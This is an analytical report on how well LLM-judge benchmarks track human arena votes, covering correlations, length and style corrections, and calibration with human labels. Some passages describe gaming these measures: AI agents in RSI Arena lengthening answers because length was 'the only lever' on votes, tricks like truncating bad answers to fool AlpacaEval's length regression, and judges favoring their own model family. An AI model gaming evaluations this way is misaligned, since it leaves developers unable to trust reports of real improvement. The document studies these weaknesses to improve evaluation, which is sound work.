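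The kind of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of judge. Asking for a single score, either as a number or in words, gave significantly better rankings than comparing each answer with one from an anchor, GPT-4-0314. GPT-4o was the only judge that did better with comparisons. This is evidence for single scores when the models being ranked differ widely, but the comparisons used only one anchor.

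Judges that did well on individual pairs were not always the best rankers, which Gera and colleagues attribute to errors that favor particular models.

They also found that many judges were more decisive than people. Where voters preferred one model about 80% of the time, Llama-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. In the random-error example, leads shrink instead. Voters have different tastes, which pulls their win rates towards 50%, and judges may also rely on shortcuts to recognize strong models.

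Decisiveness can lower a judge's agreement with voters while making its ranking more reliable. A judge that always preferred the stronger of those two models would disagree with voters on 20% of prompts, but it would rank the two correctly after a single comparison. More decisive judges tended to rank models better, with a correlation of 0.55 between decisiveness and tau.

Judges whose bias varied more from model to model, by contrast, had lower taus, with a correlation of −0.56. Gera and colleagues define a judge's bias towards a model as the average difference between the model's win rate according to the judge and according to voters, after correcting for decisiveness. Some of this correlation is automatic, because both numbers depend on how much the judge disagrees with the arena. The judges and voters also saw different prompts, so part of the measured bias may come from the prompts.

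Many judges had the same biases. Most of them strongly favored Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 ranked 27th in the arena, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Switching judges would often not have corrected these errors.

An error like this barely changes a correlation. Moving one of 63 models down 11 places reverses 11 of 1,953 pairs and lowers a perfect tau by about 0.01. The benchmark would badly mislead that model's developer, even though its correlation with the arena was almost perfect.

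## Where do the correlations weaken?

Some of the best recent evidence for judge scores comes from RSI Arena, an October 2026 experiment in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. Huang and colleagues tested the chatbots on 20 benchmarks and compared the results with arena ratings based on 795 votes.

| Measure | Scored by | Spearman correlation with plain arena ratings |
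|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Judge, single scores | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | Judge, comparisons with an anchor | 0.85 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Program | 0.82 |
| Median length of the arena answers | Count | 0.78 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Answer key | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | Answer key | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 (competition maths) | Answer key | −0.30 |

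With only ten models, a correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance, so neither maths result is clearly different from zero. The two judge benchmarks match the votes most closely. WildBench's ranking differs from the voters' by only four swaps of neighboring models.

The experiment suited WildBench in two ways. Visitors who didn't want to write a question could draw one from a bank, and most of the bank came from WildChat, the same chat logs that supplied WildBench's prompts. All ten models also share a base, so a judge's bias towards particular companies' models would have had little effect on the ranking. The judge was GPT-6 Luna, which produced the worst ranking of the five judges in Han and Kim's test on nine models from different companies. A judge that ranks one set of models well therefore may not rank another set well, although GPT-6 Luna's settings may also have differed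 between the two studies.

Arena-Hard's correlation of 0.85 is not much higher than the 0.78 for answer length, which needs no judge. The anchor may be one reason Arena-Hard's correlation is lower than WildBench's. A model level with the anchor would score 50, but the ten models scored between 1.9 and 11.2, with nine below 6 and three at 4.9. One point is about five of the 504 prompts, so most of the ranking depends on a few verdicts. Nobody has rerun the test with a weaker anchor, and the two benchmarks also differ in prompts and format, which could explain some of the gap.

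A model can do well at maths and still get low ratings from voters. The model trained by the agent Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.7% on AIME, against 21.7% for NVIDIA's own version, but came ninth of ten in the plain ratings. It reasoned at length before answering, and the arena hid this reasoning. In 8.6% of its answers, the reasoning used up the whole limit, and the arena had to prompt it for a final answer.

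### After three more days of training

Each agent then received its own model's arena battles and had three more days to improve the model. The researchers rated the new versions in a second arena, using 1,096 of its votes. Huang and colleagues report that WildBench scores still had a correlation of 0.79 with the arena ratings.

The fall from 0.95 to 0.79 mixes two kinds of rating. The first figure uses the plain ratings and the second the style-controlled ones. Recalculating both from the published scores gives a fairer comparison:

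| Spearman correlation, ten models | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench, plain ratings | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| WildBench, style-controlled ratings | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, plain ratings | 0.85 | about 0.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0, style-controlled ratings | about 0.7 | about 0.4 |

Arena-Hard's correlation fell furthest. Eight of the ten models now scored between 3.8 and 5.5, a range worth about nine prompts.

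Developers usually want to know whether a new version of a model is better than the last one. Huang and colleagues tested whether benchmarks can show this by comparing each model's change in overall benchmark progress with its change in human rating, measured against NVIDIA's version. The correlation was −0.19, so benchmark gains did not track gains in human rating.

This result is only limited evidence about judges, because overall progress is a median over 12 benchmarks and a judge grades only three of them. For WildBench alone, the published scores give a correlation of 0.26, which is also indistinguishable from zero with only ten models. The model with the largest rating gain, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gained 172 rating points and also gained the most on WildBench, 9.9 points. But the model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 rating points while its WildBench score fell by 1.1.

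The correlation is weaker here partly because the votes are noisy. Most of the ratings have a margin of error of 40 to 50 points, so a change of less than about 60 points could be due to chance. Six of the ten changes were smaller than that, so the votes can't reliably show whether the new versions of those six models were better.

A correlation can weaken because the models become more alike, the tasks change, voters prefer different qualities from those a judge scores highly, or developers train their models to score well with a judge.

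### Closer models

The second-round models were much closer together, with a standard deviation of 47 points in their plain ratings, compared with 97 in the first round. A narrower spread lowers the correlation even if the judge is just as good, an effect called restriction of range.

Suppose a set of models has arena ratings with a standard deviation of 100 points, and a judge's scores, converted to the same scale, equal those ratings plus a random error. If the correlation is 0.95, the ratings account for 0.95², or 90.25%, of the variance in the judge's scores. The variance of the ratings is 100², or 10,000, so the variance of the scores is 10,000/0.9025, or about 11,080. The remaining 1,080 is the variance of the judge's error, which gives the error a standard deviation of about 33 points.

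Now the same judge scores models whose ratings have a standard deviation of only 30 points. The variance of the ratings is 900, and the error variance is still 1,080. The ratings account for 900/1,980, or 45%, of the variance in the scores, so the correlation is the square root of 0.45, or about 0.67.

In general, if r is the original correlation and u is the new spread divided by the old one, the new correlation is

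$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

| Original correlation | Half the spread | 30% of the spread | 20% of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

The judge in this example makes errors of the same typical size throughout, but they are more likely to put two models in the wrong order when the models are close. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, the judge orders two models correctly 98% of the time when they are 100 points apart and 67% of the time when they are 20 points apart.

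RSI Arena offers a rough check of the formula, which applies to Pearson's r. In the first round, r between WildBench and the plain ratings was 0.86. Shrinking the spread to 49% of its first-round size should lower r to 0.64, and the second-round figure was 0.70. The smaller spread is therefore enough to explain the whole fall, though with only ten models, other causes may have cancelled each other out.

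Gao and colleagues isolated the effect by keeping the models, prompts and judges the same and changing only which pairs of models counted. They calculated Kendall's tau from all pairs, then only from pairs whose arena ratings differed by less than a limit, which they lowered step by step. They excluded pairs with overlapping arena confidence intervals, so voters had a clear preference in every remaining pair.

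Nearly all the judges did much worse on close pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge and AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by 0.25 when the ratings differed by only about 40 points, which means 12 or 13 more pairs in every 100 were in the wrong order. A 40-point lead corresponds to winning 56% of decisive votes, and many decisions between two versions of a model involve leads no bigger than that.

### Strong models in 2025

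The older benchmarks' correlations with arena ratings had fallen by 2025. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared several benchmarks with the arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 models from April 2025.

| Benchmark | Spearman, all 23 models | Spearman, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (a program checks the answers) | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.91 | 0.34 |
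| AlpacaEval, plain | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.75 | 0.16 |

The last column shows correlations recalculated from the published scores for the ten models that the arena ranked highest. The paper gives two IFEval figures, 0.92 with loose checking and 0.88 with strict checking. Arena-Hard correlates strongly with the human ranking across the whole set, but only weakly among the top ten. It ranks Gemini 1.5 Flash third and Qwen 2.5 72B fourth of those ten, while voters ranked them ninth and tenth. On the other 13 models, its correlation is 0.86.

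Liu and colleagues note that every benchmark they tested did worse than in the study that introduced it, AlpacaEval especially. They think this is probably because they tested stronger models. The figures for the top ten support this, but stronger models can't explain all of AlpacaEval's decline, because the 23 models still ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash, tenth in the arena, to an open model in 119th place. AlpacaEval also made some large ranking errors. Voters ranked Llama 3.1 405B fifth of the 23, but the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval put it 13th, behind Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller model.

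IFEval shows that a benchmark can correlate highly with Arena ratings without measuring whether answers are useful or pleasant to read. Its 541 prompts contain formatting rules, and its scores tracked Arena ratings as well as Arena-Hard's did, because models that are better in general also tend to follow such rules better. Averaging the IFEval and Arena-Hard rankings raised the correlation to 0.95, so their errors apparently differ.

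Liu and colleagues also tested their own benchmark, AlignEval, which grades a model's judgments instead of its answers. The model judges 2,671 pairs of other models' answers, and its score is how often it agrees with a strong judge. The idea is that a model that recognizes good answers will also write them. AlignEval's correlation with the arena was 0.86 when GPT-4o was the strong judge and 0.89 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was. Combining it with IFEval raised the correlation to 0.95 in both cases. Testing a new model this way requires no calls to a commercial judge.

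### A change of coefficient

Some of the decline between studies arises only because they use different correlation coefficients. WildBench's best-known figure is a Pearson correlation of 0.98, while the average single-anchor ranking that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested had a Kendall's tau of 0.48 with the arena.

Kendall's tau is nearly always lower than Pearson's r for the same data. If ratings and scores follow a normal distribution, the two are related by

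$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi\,\tau}{2}\right)$$

For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.48 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.68. The fall from 0.98 to 0.68 is still large, but much smaller than the unconverted fall from 0.98 to 0.48. Similarly, a Pearson correlation of 0.95 corresponds to a tau of only 0.80. These conversions are rough because leaderboard scores don't follow a normal distribution exactly.

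The judge in the earlier example also had a correlation close to 0.68 when the spread of the models shrank to 30%. If the 22 models in the anchor study were that close together, their closeness could explain most of the study's low correlation with human votes.

### New kinds of task

A judge that works well on chat answers may do worse on longer and more technical work. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents an arena for data analysis. Users upload their own data and describe what they want to know. Two models each write and run code, draw charts and produce a full report, and the user votes for one report without knowing which model wrote it. The reports average 13 pages and about 3,200 words. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models.

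The researchers then gave 500 of these comparisons to three judges and computed a ranking from each judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Verdicts that match the user's vote | Spearman correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |

The judges agreed with individual votes about as often as the panel of 17 judges did on ordinary chat answers, but their rankings differed from the human ranking much more than in most chat studies.

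The small sample explains some of this. Each model appears in about 83 of the 500 comparisons, which gives its win rate a margin of error of about 11 points. Random errors in the judge's verdicts also narrow the gaps between models' win rates, so a better model could easily finish behind a weaker one. With 12 models, the 95% interval for the highest correlation, 0.643, runs from 0.11 to 0.89.

But some of the disagreement was systematic. Users chose the report with more charts 69.7% of the time, while the judges chose it 56.7% of the time on average. For the report with more pages, the figures were 68.9% and 57.6%. The judges were more likely than users to prefer the analysis that had run more tools and produced more files. Word count made almost no difference to the gap between users and judges, so users weren't simply choosing longer text.

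The choice of prompts can affect the correlation even when the task is always a chat answer. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o give single scores to the same 18 models on two sets of prompts. The Spearman correlation between the average scores and the arena ratings was 0.96 with Arena-Hard's prompts but 0.85 with AlpacaEval's. Arena-Hard's prompts come from arena users and are harder, and either property could explain the higher correlation.

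None of these studies varies only the task. DSArena differs from the chat studies in its models, judges and voters, and its users know their own data better than a judge does. A better test would have the same models answer chat questions and write data reports, with human votes on both.

### Different values

Voters and judges can also give different weight to the same differences between two answers. In 37 of the 500 DSArena comparisons, the three judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct.

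| Who chose | Share choosing the more correct report |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% |
| Users | 40.5% |

One sampled comparison involved a survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event happens. The user chose the report with the stronger charts, but all three judges chose the other one. The reasons two of them gave were that this report properly handled cases where the event hadn't happened by the end of the data, and that it didn't treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

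Users who can't check the statistics have good reason to vote for clear charts, so a low correlation with their votes may even count in a judge's favor. However, the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, and they would tend to choose that report whether or not they were right about it. The human figure is also uncertain, because users chose the more correct report 15 times out of 37, which is compatible with an even split.

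Each judge differed from the users on about 165 of the 500 comparisons, so these 37 conflicts can explain at most about a quarter of the disagreement.

Fiction has no correct answer to grade against. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether models trained to reason at length write better short stories. It used 60 pairs of stories based on 20 story ideas. In 40 pairs, one story was by GPT-5 and the other by the older GPT-4o. In the other 20, one was by DeepSeek-R1 and the other by DeepSeek-V3, a model built on the same base without the reasoning training. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair and chose the story they preferred.

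As the judge, a group of open models scored each story separately on five qualities, including empathy and engagement. In each pair, the story with the higher average score won.

| Matchup | Votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, normal reasoning | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 against GPT-4o, high reasoning | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
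| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns measure different things, so the gap between 55.2% and 98.3% doesn't prove an error. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that always chose GPT-5 would agree with the majority every time and rank the two models correctly. For the GPT models, the judge may simply be more decisive than the readers.

The DeepSeek result is harder to defend, since the readers leaned towards V3 while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The human preference is uncertain, because its 95% interval runs from 27% to 58%, which includes an even split. Still, the judge favored R1 far more consistently than the human votes justified.

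The readers hardly agreed with each other either. Two readers made the same overall choice 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. One student chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, another in 37%. The researchers think the readers had different but genuine tastes, since most were consistent about which qualities they preferred, and all seven agreed on a few pairs where one story was clearly better. A single ranking, whether from votes or from a judge, does not show this disagreement.

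The judge had passed an earlier test, in which its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the average human ratings on 80% of a set of 97 older stories. The researchers had used the same stories to choose which model would score each quality, so the figure is probably too high. Those stories came from Reddit users and from 2023 models, many of them weak, and differed much more in quality than the stories by strong models that the judge later had to choose between. The differences between the later stories were small and partly a matter of taste. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which GPT-5 tends to write. But sentence length hardly differed between the two DeepSeek models, so it can't be the whole explanation.

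The study used one judging method and only seven readers, all from one university. A judge that compared the stories directly might have chosen differently.

### Training towards the judge

A correlation between judge scores and Arena ratings describes only the models available when it was measured. If developers then train new models to score well with a judge, the scores can rise faster than the quality that people see.

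WildBench's 2024 results contain a possible example. A version of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, beat the much larger Llama-3-70B by a wide margin on AlpacaEval but trailed it on WildBench and Arena-Hard. The smaller model had been trained with SimPO, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one.

| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with SimPO | Llama-3-70B | Share of the gap that SimPO closed |
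|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 22.9 | 44.7 | 34.4 | 190% |
| WB-Reward (pairwise) | −14.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 | 80% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 33.8 | 41.1 | 64% |
| WB-Score (single score) | 45.7 | 53.9 | 60.4 | 56% |

SimPO improved the small model on every measure, so the gain isn't specific to one benchmark, but its size varies. Judging by AlpacaEval, a few hours or days of extra training can improve a model more than a ninefold increase in parameters. On WB-Score, the gain is about half the difference between the two original models.

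Lin and colleagues attribute the contrast to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its judging prompt. The SimPO model did about as well as Llama-3-70B on WildBench's information-seeking and creative tasks, the kinds that AlpacaEval mostly contains, but fell behind on the others. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect a real difference in the model's performance on easy and hard prompts, rather than the model having learned to write what the judge scores highly.

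The two WildBench metrics use the same prompts, the same judge and nearly the same instructions, but they also disagree about this model. The pairwise metric ranks it above Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5-72B, while the single-score metric ranks it below both. This fits what Tripathi and colleagues found, that pairwise verdicts are easier to sway with a change of tone. One model isn't enough to establish the pattern, and WildBench's table gives no arena rating for the SimPO version, so it is unclear which metric came closer to how voters would have judged it.

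AlignEval is open to more direct manipulation. It tests only how well a model judges answers, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it specifically to judge, without improving the answers it writes. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues suggest combining AlignEval with IFEval, which tests whether the model's own answers follow instructions.

Training a model to win votes can weaken the correlation between grader scores and arena ratings just as well. In the second round of RSI Arena, one agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its system prompt and training data to get longer answers. Another agent used a reward model to choose between its models. By the agent's own measurement, the reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

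The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. The model rose from last to first among the ten in the plain ratings, but only from ninth to sixth on WildBench. Many of its earlier answers had been too short to be useful, so some of the gain was surely real. This one model accounts for half of the total squared rank difference between WildBench and the plain ratings in that round.

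A developer who has used a judge to choose training data or to pick the best version of a model can't use that judge's score as independent evidence that the model improved. A different judge helps only if it doesn't share the first one's biases, so new human votes on the old and new versions are a safer check.

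## Can judge scores be corrected for length, style and error?

If a judge overrates long answers by a predictable amount, researchers can try to subtract that amount from the scores. This takes very little extra work because they can reuse the judge's existing verdicts. With a small set of human votes, they can also correct for errors whose cause is unknown.

### WildBench's margin

Lin and colleagues propose the simplest rule, which turns a slight win into a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. Clear wins count in full regardless of length.

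In the earlier ten-prompt example, the tested model scored 5, with two slight wins worth half a point each. Suppose K is 500 and the model's answers in both slight wins were over 500 characters longer than the anchor's. Both wins then become ties, so the total reward falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the score from 5 to −5.

Lin and colleagues tried setting K to 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and infinity (which turns the rule off). They chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human ratings.

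| Anchor | Pearson, top 6 models | Pearson, all 14 | Spearman, all 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.974 → 0.992 | 0.961 → 0.973 | 0.965 → 0.969 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.985 → 0.973 | 0.974 → 0.976 | 0.982 → 0.974 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 0.976 → 0.977 | 0.965 → 0.969 | 0.965 → 0.961 |
| Average of all three | 0.984 → 0.984 | 0.973 → 0.976 | 0.978 → 0.974 |

The rule barely changed the correlations for the three-anchor average, the main metric. Pearson's r for all 14 models rose by 0.003, Spearman's rho fell by 0.004, and Kendall's tau stayed at 0.912. Even the small rise overstates the benefit, because Lin and colleagues chose K and measured the correlation on the same models. A fair test would use a different set of models for each step.

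Perhaps there was little length bias to remove. Lin and colleagues point out that Llama-2-70B-chat and Llama-3-70B both write answers of nearly 3,000 characters but rank 33rd and 5th of 40. Length alone therefore doesn't determine the ranking, but a judge that gave every long answer a small bonus could also produce these ranks.

The rule also has a sharp cutoff, so a slight winner loses its half point if it is 501 characters longer but keeps it if it is 499 characters longer. The rule does not correct cases where length turned a slight win into a clear one.

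### Predicting the win rate at equal length

AlpacaEval uses a regression instead of a cutoff. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the anchor's. They fit the judge's preferences with three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

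Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is the tested model's strength relative to the anchor's. The length term depends on the difference between the two answers' lengths, divided by the standard deviation s of such differences. Tanh flattens out, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The instruction term adjusts for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the anchor.

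To get the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all prompts. Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the anchor's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61. The three terms add up to 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. With the length term set to zero, the chance is 40%.

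The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. Dubois and colleagues told several models either to be concise or to "Answer with as much detail as possible". Depending only on this instruction, the win rate of a GPT-4 Turbo preview ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it.

GPT-4-0613, which writes short answers, rose 20 places on the leaderboard as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel, whose answers are more than twice as long, fell eight places as its win rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%.

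We can be less sure that the correction brings the ranking closer to the arena's. Dubois and colleagues report that the Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 on 38 models, with a p-value of 0.07. In the comparisons described earlier, the corrected version did worse than the plain one on WildBench's 14 models and no better on Liu and colleagues' 23, even though Liu and colleagues used a style-controlled arena ranking.

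A regression also creates a new way to cheat. If a model's bad answers are all cut to a few characters, the regression attributes their losses to length and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. Doing this to GPT-4's answers gave them an uncorrected win rate of 3.7% but a corrected one of 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty on the length coefficient φ, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first. This reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the uncorrected one.

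### Style control for judges

Li and colleagues correct Arena-Hard in a similar way, with the same four style terms that the arena uses for human votes. Each term is based on a relative difference:

$$z = \frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

Answers of 600 and 400 tokens give z = 200/1,000 = 0.2, before a final normalization. If the fitted coefficient for length is 1, the longer answer gains 0.2 in strength, or about 35 Elo points, which the fit now attributes to length instead of to the model.

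Against a style-controlled arena ranking, the correction raised Arena-Hard's confidence agreement from 94.4% to 98.6%. Kendall's tau rose from 0.853 to 0.937, putting eight more of the 190 model pairs in the arena's order. But the paper also compares uncorrected judge scores with uncorrected votes on the same kind of prompts, and that comparison changes how the gain should be interpreted.

| Judge scores | Arena ranking, hard English prompts | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Kendall |
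|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 98.6% | 0.967 | 0.874 |
| Plain | Style-controlled | 94.4% | 0.949 | 0.853 |
| Style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 0.986 | 0.937 |

Confidence agreement is as high when neither the judge's scores nor the voters' ratings are corrected as when both are. Much of the rise from 94.4% therefore comes from treating the two alike. The rank correlations, however, are higher when both are corrected, so the judge and the voters probably agree more about substance than about style.

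Style control also turned the gain from asking a model to be more detailed into a loss. With that instruction, Llama-3.1-70B's plain score rose from 44.5 to 53.5, but its style-controlled score fell from 41.7 to 39.8. The style-controlled scores of GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash each fell by 4.3 points. An instruction to use as much formatting as possible barely changed Llama's plain score but lowered its style-controlled score by 6.8 points.

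Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the corrected scores through length or formatting. That may be right, but the drops in score could also mean that the correction subtracts too much. Without human votes on these answers, it is hard to know whether the extra detail made them better or worse.

### What if the longer answer really is better?

A user who asks for a business plan may prefer the longer of two responses because only it covers the costs. Removing the effect of length from the scores would then also remove the effect of this difference in quality.

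A single judge's preference for longer answers can be partly bias and partly good judgment. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges with answers padded mostly with filler, and with answers cut short so that the longer version was more complete. Three judges favored the padded answers, but the same three also chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. A Claude judge slightly favored the unpadded answers and still chose the complete answer 96% of the time.

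Collecting more comparisons can't always separate an answer's real quality from the judge's bias toward length. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for rankings of single answers. Suppose the judge responds to an answer's apparent quality, θ + cx, where θ is its real quality, x is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and c is the bonus for length. A long answer with θ = 2 and a bonus of 1 has the same apparent quality as one with θ = 3 and no bonus, so every comparison comes out with the same probability in both cases. Xu and colleagues confirmed that collecting 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

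AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard partly avoid this problem because they estimate one strength per model, and each model writes both long and short answers. The fit can therefore measure how a model's chance of winning changes with length, but not why it changes. If a model writes more on the prompts where it has more to say, its longer answers are better, and the fit wrongly attributes that improvement to style.

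The same kind of correction helps on some data and hurts on others. On a subset of LLMBar's misleading pairs, a correction for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 58% to 86%. Xu and colleagues fitted this correction using human verdicts, which gave it an advantage over one based on comparisons alone. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the method found 52% of the best summaries without a length correction and 43% with one.

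They propose two remedies. One is for a developer to collect a few trusted verdicts and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In their tests, no harmful correction passed this check when there were ten or more trusted verdicts per set of answers. However, only 34% of the useful corrections passed with ten verdicts, and 59% with 40.

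The other remedy is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them. Both versions have the same real quality, so the comparison isolates the judge's preference for length, c. If the judge picks the longer version 73% of the time, averaged over both orders, then c = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This method measures the reward for wordiness without including the reward for real completeness, but someone has to produce the paired versions.

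Dubois and colleagues make a more modest case for length control, describing the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption. The assumption is sensible for a leaderboard where entrants can lengthen their answers by adding one line to a prompt. It makes less sense for a developer whose users want thorough answers.

### Correcting with human votes

Calibration needs only a sample of comparisons with both a human and a judge verdict, whereas length control needs a theory of what the judge gets wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample to estimate two rates. The rate q₁ is how often the judge agrees when people prefer the tested model, and q₀ is how often it agrees when they prefer the opponent.

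If people prefer the model in a share θ of all comparisons, the judge's win rate for it will be

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

This is the earlier formula for a judge's win rate, now with separate rates for wins and losses. Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 70%, and the model really wins 500 of 1,000 comparisons. The judge correctly labels 450 of the wins but also labels 150 of the 500 losses as wins, so it reports a win rate of 60%. The formula gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 50%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

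The corrected figure is less precise than it looks, because q₀ and q₁ are estimates too. With n judged comparisons, and m₁ human-labeled wins and m₀ losses, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \dfrac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

In the example, 1,000 judged comparisons and 100 human labels of each kind give a margin of error of about 10 points. An unlimited number of judged comparisons would only reduce it to 9. Using the 200 human votes as a small poll, without the judge, would give a margin of 7.

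Lee and colleagues examine this serious drawback. Their formula implies that, if the two rates are equal, a judge must match more than about 85% of votes for its verdicts to beat the human votes alone, even if the supply of verdicts is unlimited. None of the seven judges they tested on arena comparisons was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

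The main arena test used six models from 2023, with 10% of the human votes for calibration and the rest as ground truth. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error in each model's win rate close to zero. But the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, much wider than the six-point gap between the real win rates of Alpaca-13B and FastChat-T5.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the correction improved the ranking. Their average Kendall's tau values imply the following number of reversed pairs, out of 15:

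| Judge | Reversed pairs, raw | Reversed pairs, corrected | Fully correct ranking, raw | Fully correct ranking, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, 40% of votes for calibration | 0.4 | 0.2 | 61% | 75% |

Gemini made the same number of errors every time, so the correction had a steady bias to remove. GPT-4.1 was already nearly right, and the correction mostly added noise until the calibration sample grew.

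Old human labels can still be used to correct a new model's scores, even if it wins much more or less often than the models in the calibration sample, provided that q₀ and q₁ stay the same. These rates could easily change if the new model has an unusual style. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for groups such as short and long answers, which takes more labels.

Sood calibrates the gap between two single scores instead of a win or loss. A curve fitted to trusted verdicts turns each gap D into a probability of winning, 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), and the average over all prompts is the estimated win rate. In Sood's data, with scores from 0 to 1, β is 4.26. Gaps of 0.10, 0 and −0.05 on three prompts become 60%, 50% and 45%, for an average win rate of about 52%. Counting only which answer scored higher would give 50%.

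The evidence for this method is thin. When the judge, GPT-4.1-nano, scored two answers differently, it gave the better answer the higher score 73.6% of the time, but many of these pairs combined answers to different prompts. On 49 pairs that shared a prompt, it gave both answers the same score in 46.9% and got 22 of the other 26 right. Eighteen of those 26 involved a deliberately unhelpful system, and it got only four of the remaining eight right. The trusted verdicts came from GPT-5, not people, so the test shows at most how well a cheaper model can reproduce GPT-5's verdicts.

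### Errors that remain

Length and style control remove only the effects of the features they measure. A confident tone adds no headers or bold text, so the answers that Tripathi and colleagues rewrote to sound more assertive would keep most of their advantage. If a judge misses an invented statistic, neither method lowers the answer's score. Calibration can correct the average effect of such errors, but it doesn't correct individual verdicts, and it treats the voters' mistakes as the truth.

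A judge's preference for its own model family is especially hard to remove. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from the same four families. No judge saw its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%, so the family bonus was 7.6 points. The comparison with other judges is necessary because Qwen wrote the best answers, so high support from the Qwen judge would not by itself show family bias.

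All four families showed such a bonus, averaging 6.7 points. For comparison, the median gap between neighboring models in AlpacaEval's top ten was 1.09 points. Controlling for answer length, style similarity and estimated quality did not reduce the bonus, and neither did adding human verdicts. *Play Favorites* (2025) also found that adding a length term barely changed estimates of self- and family-bias.

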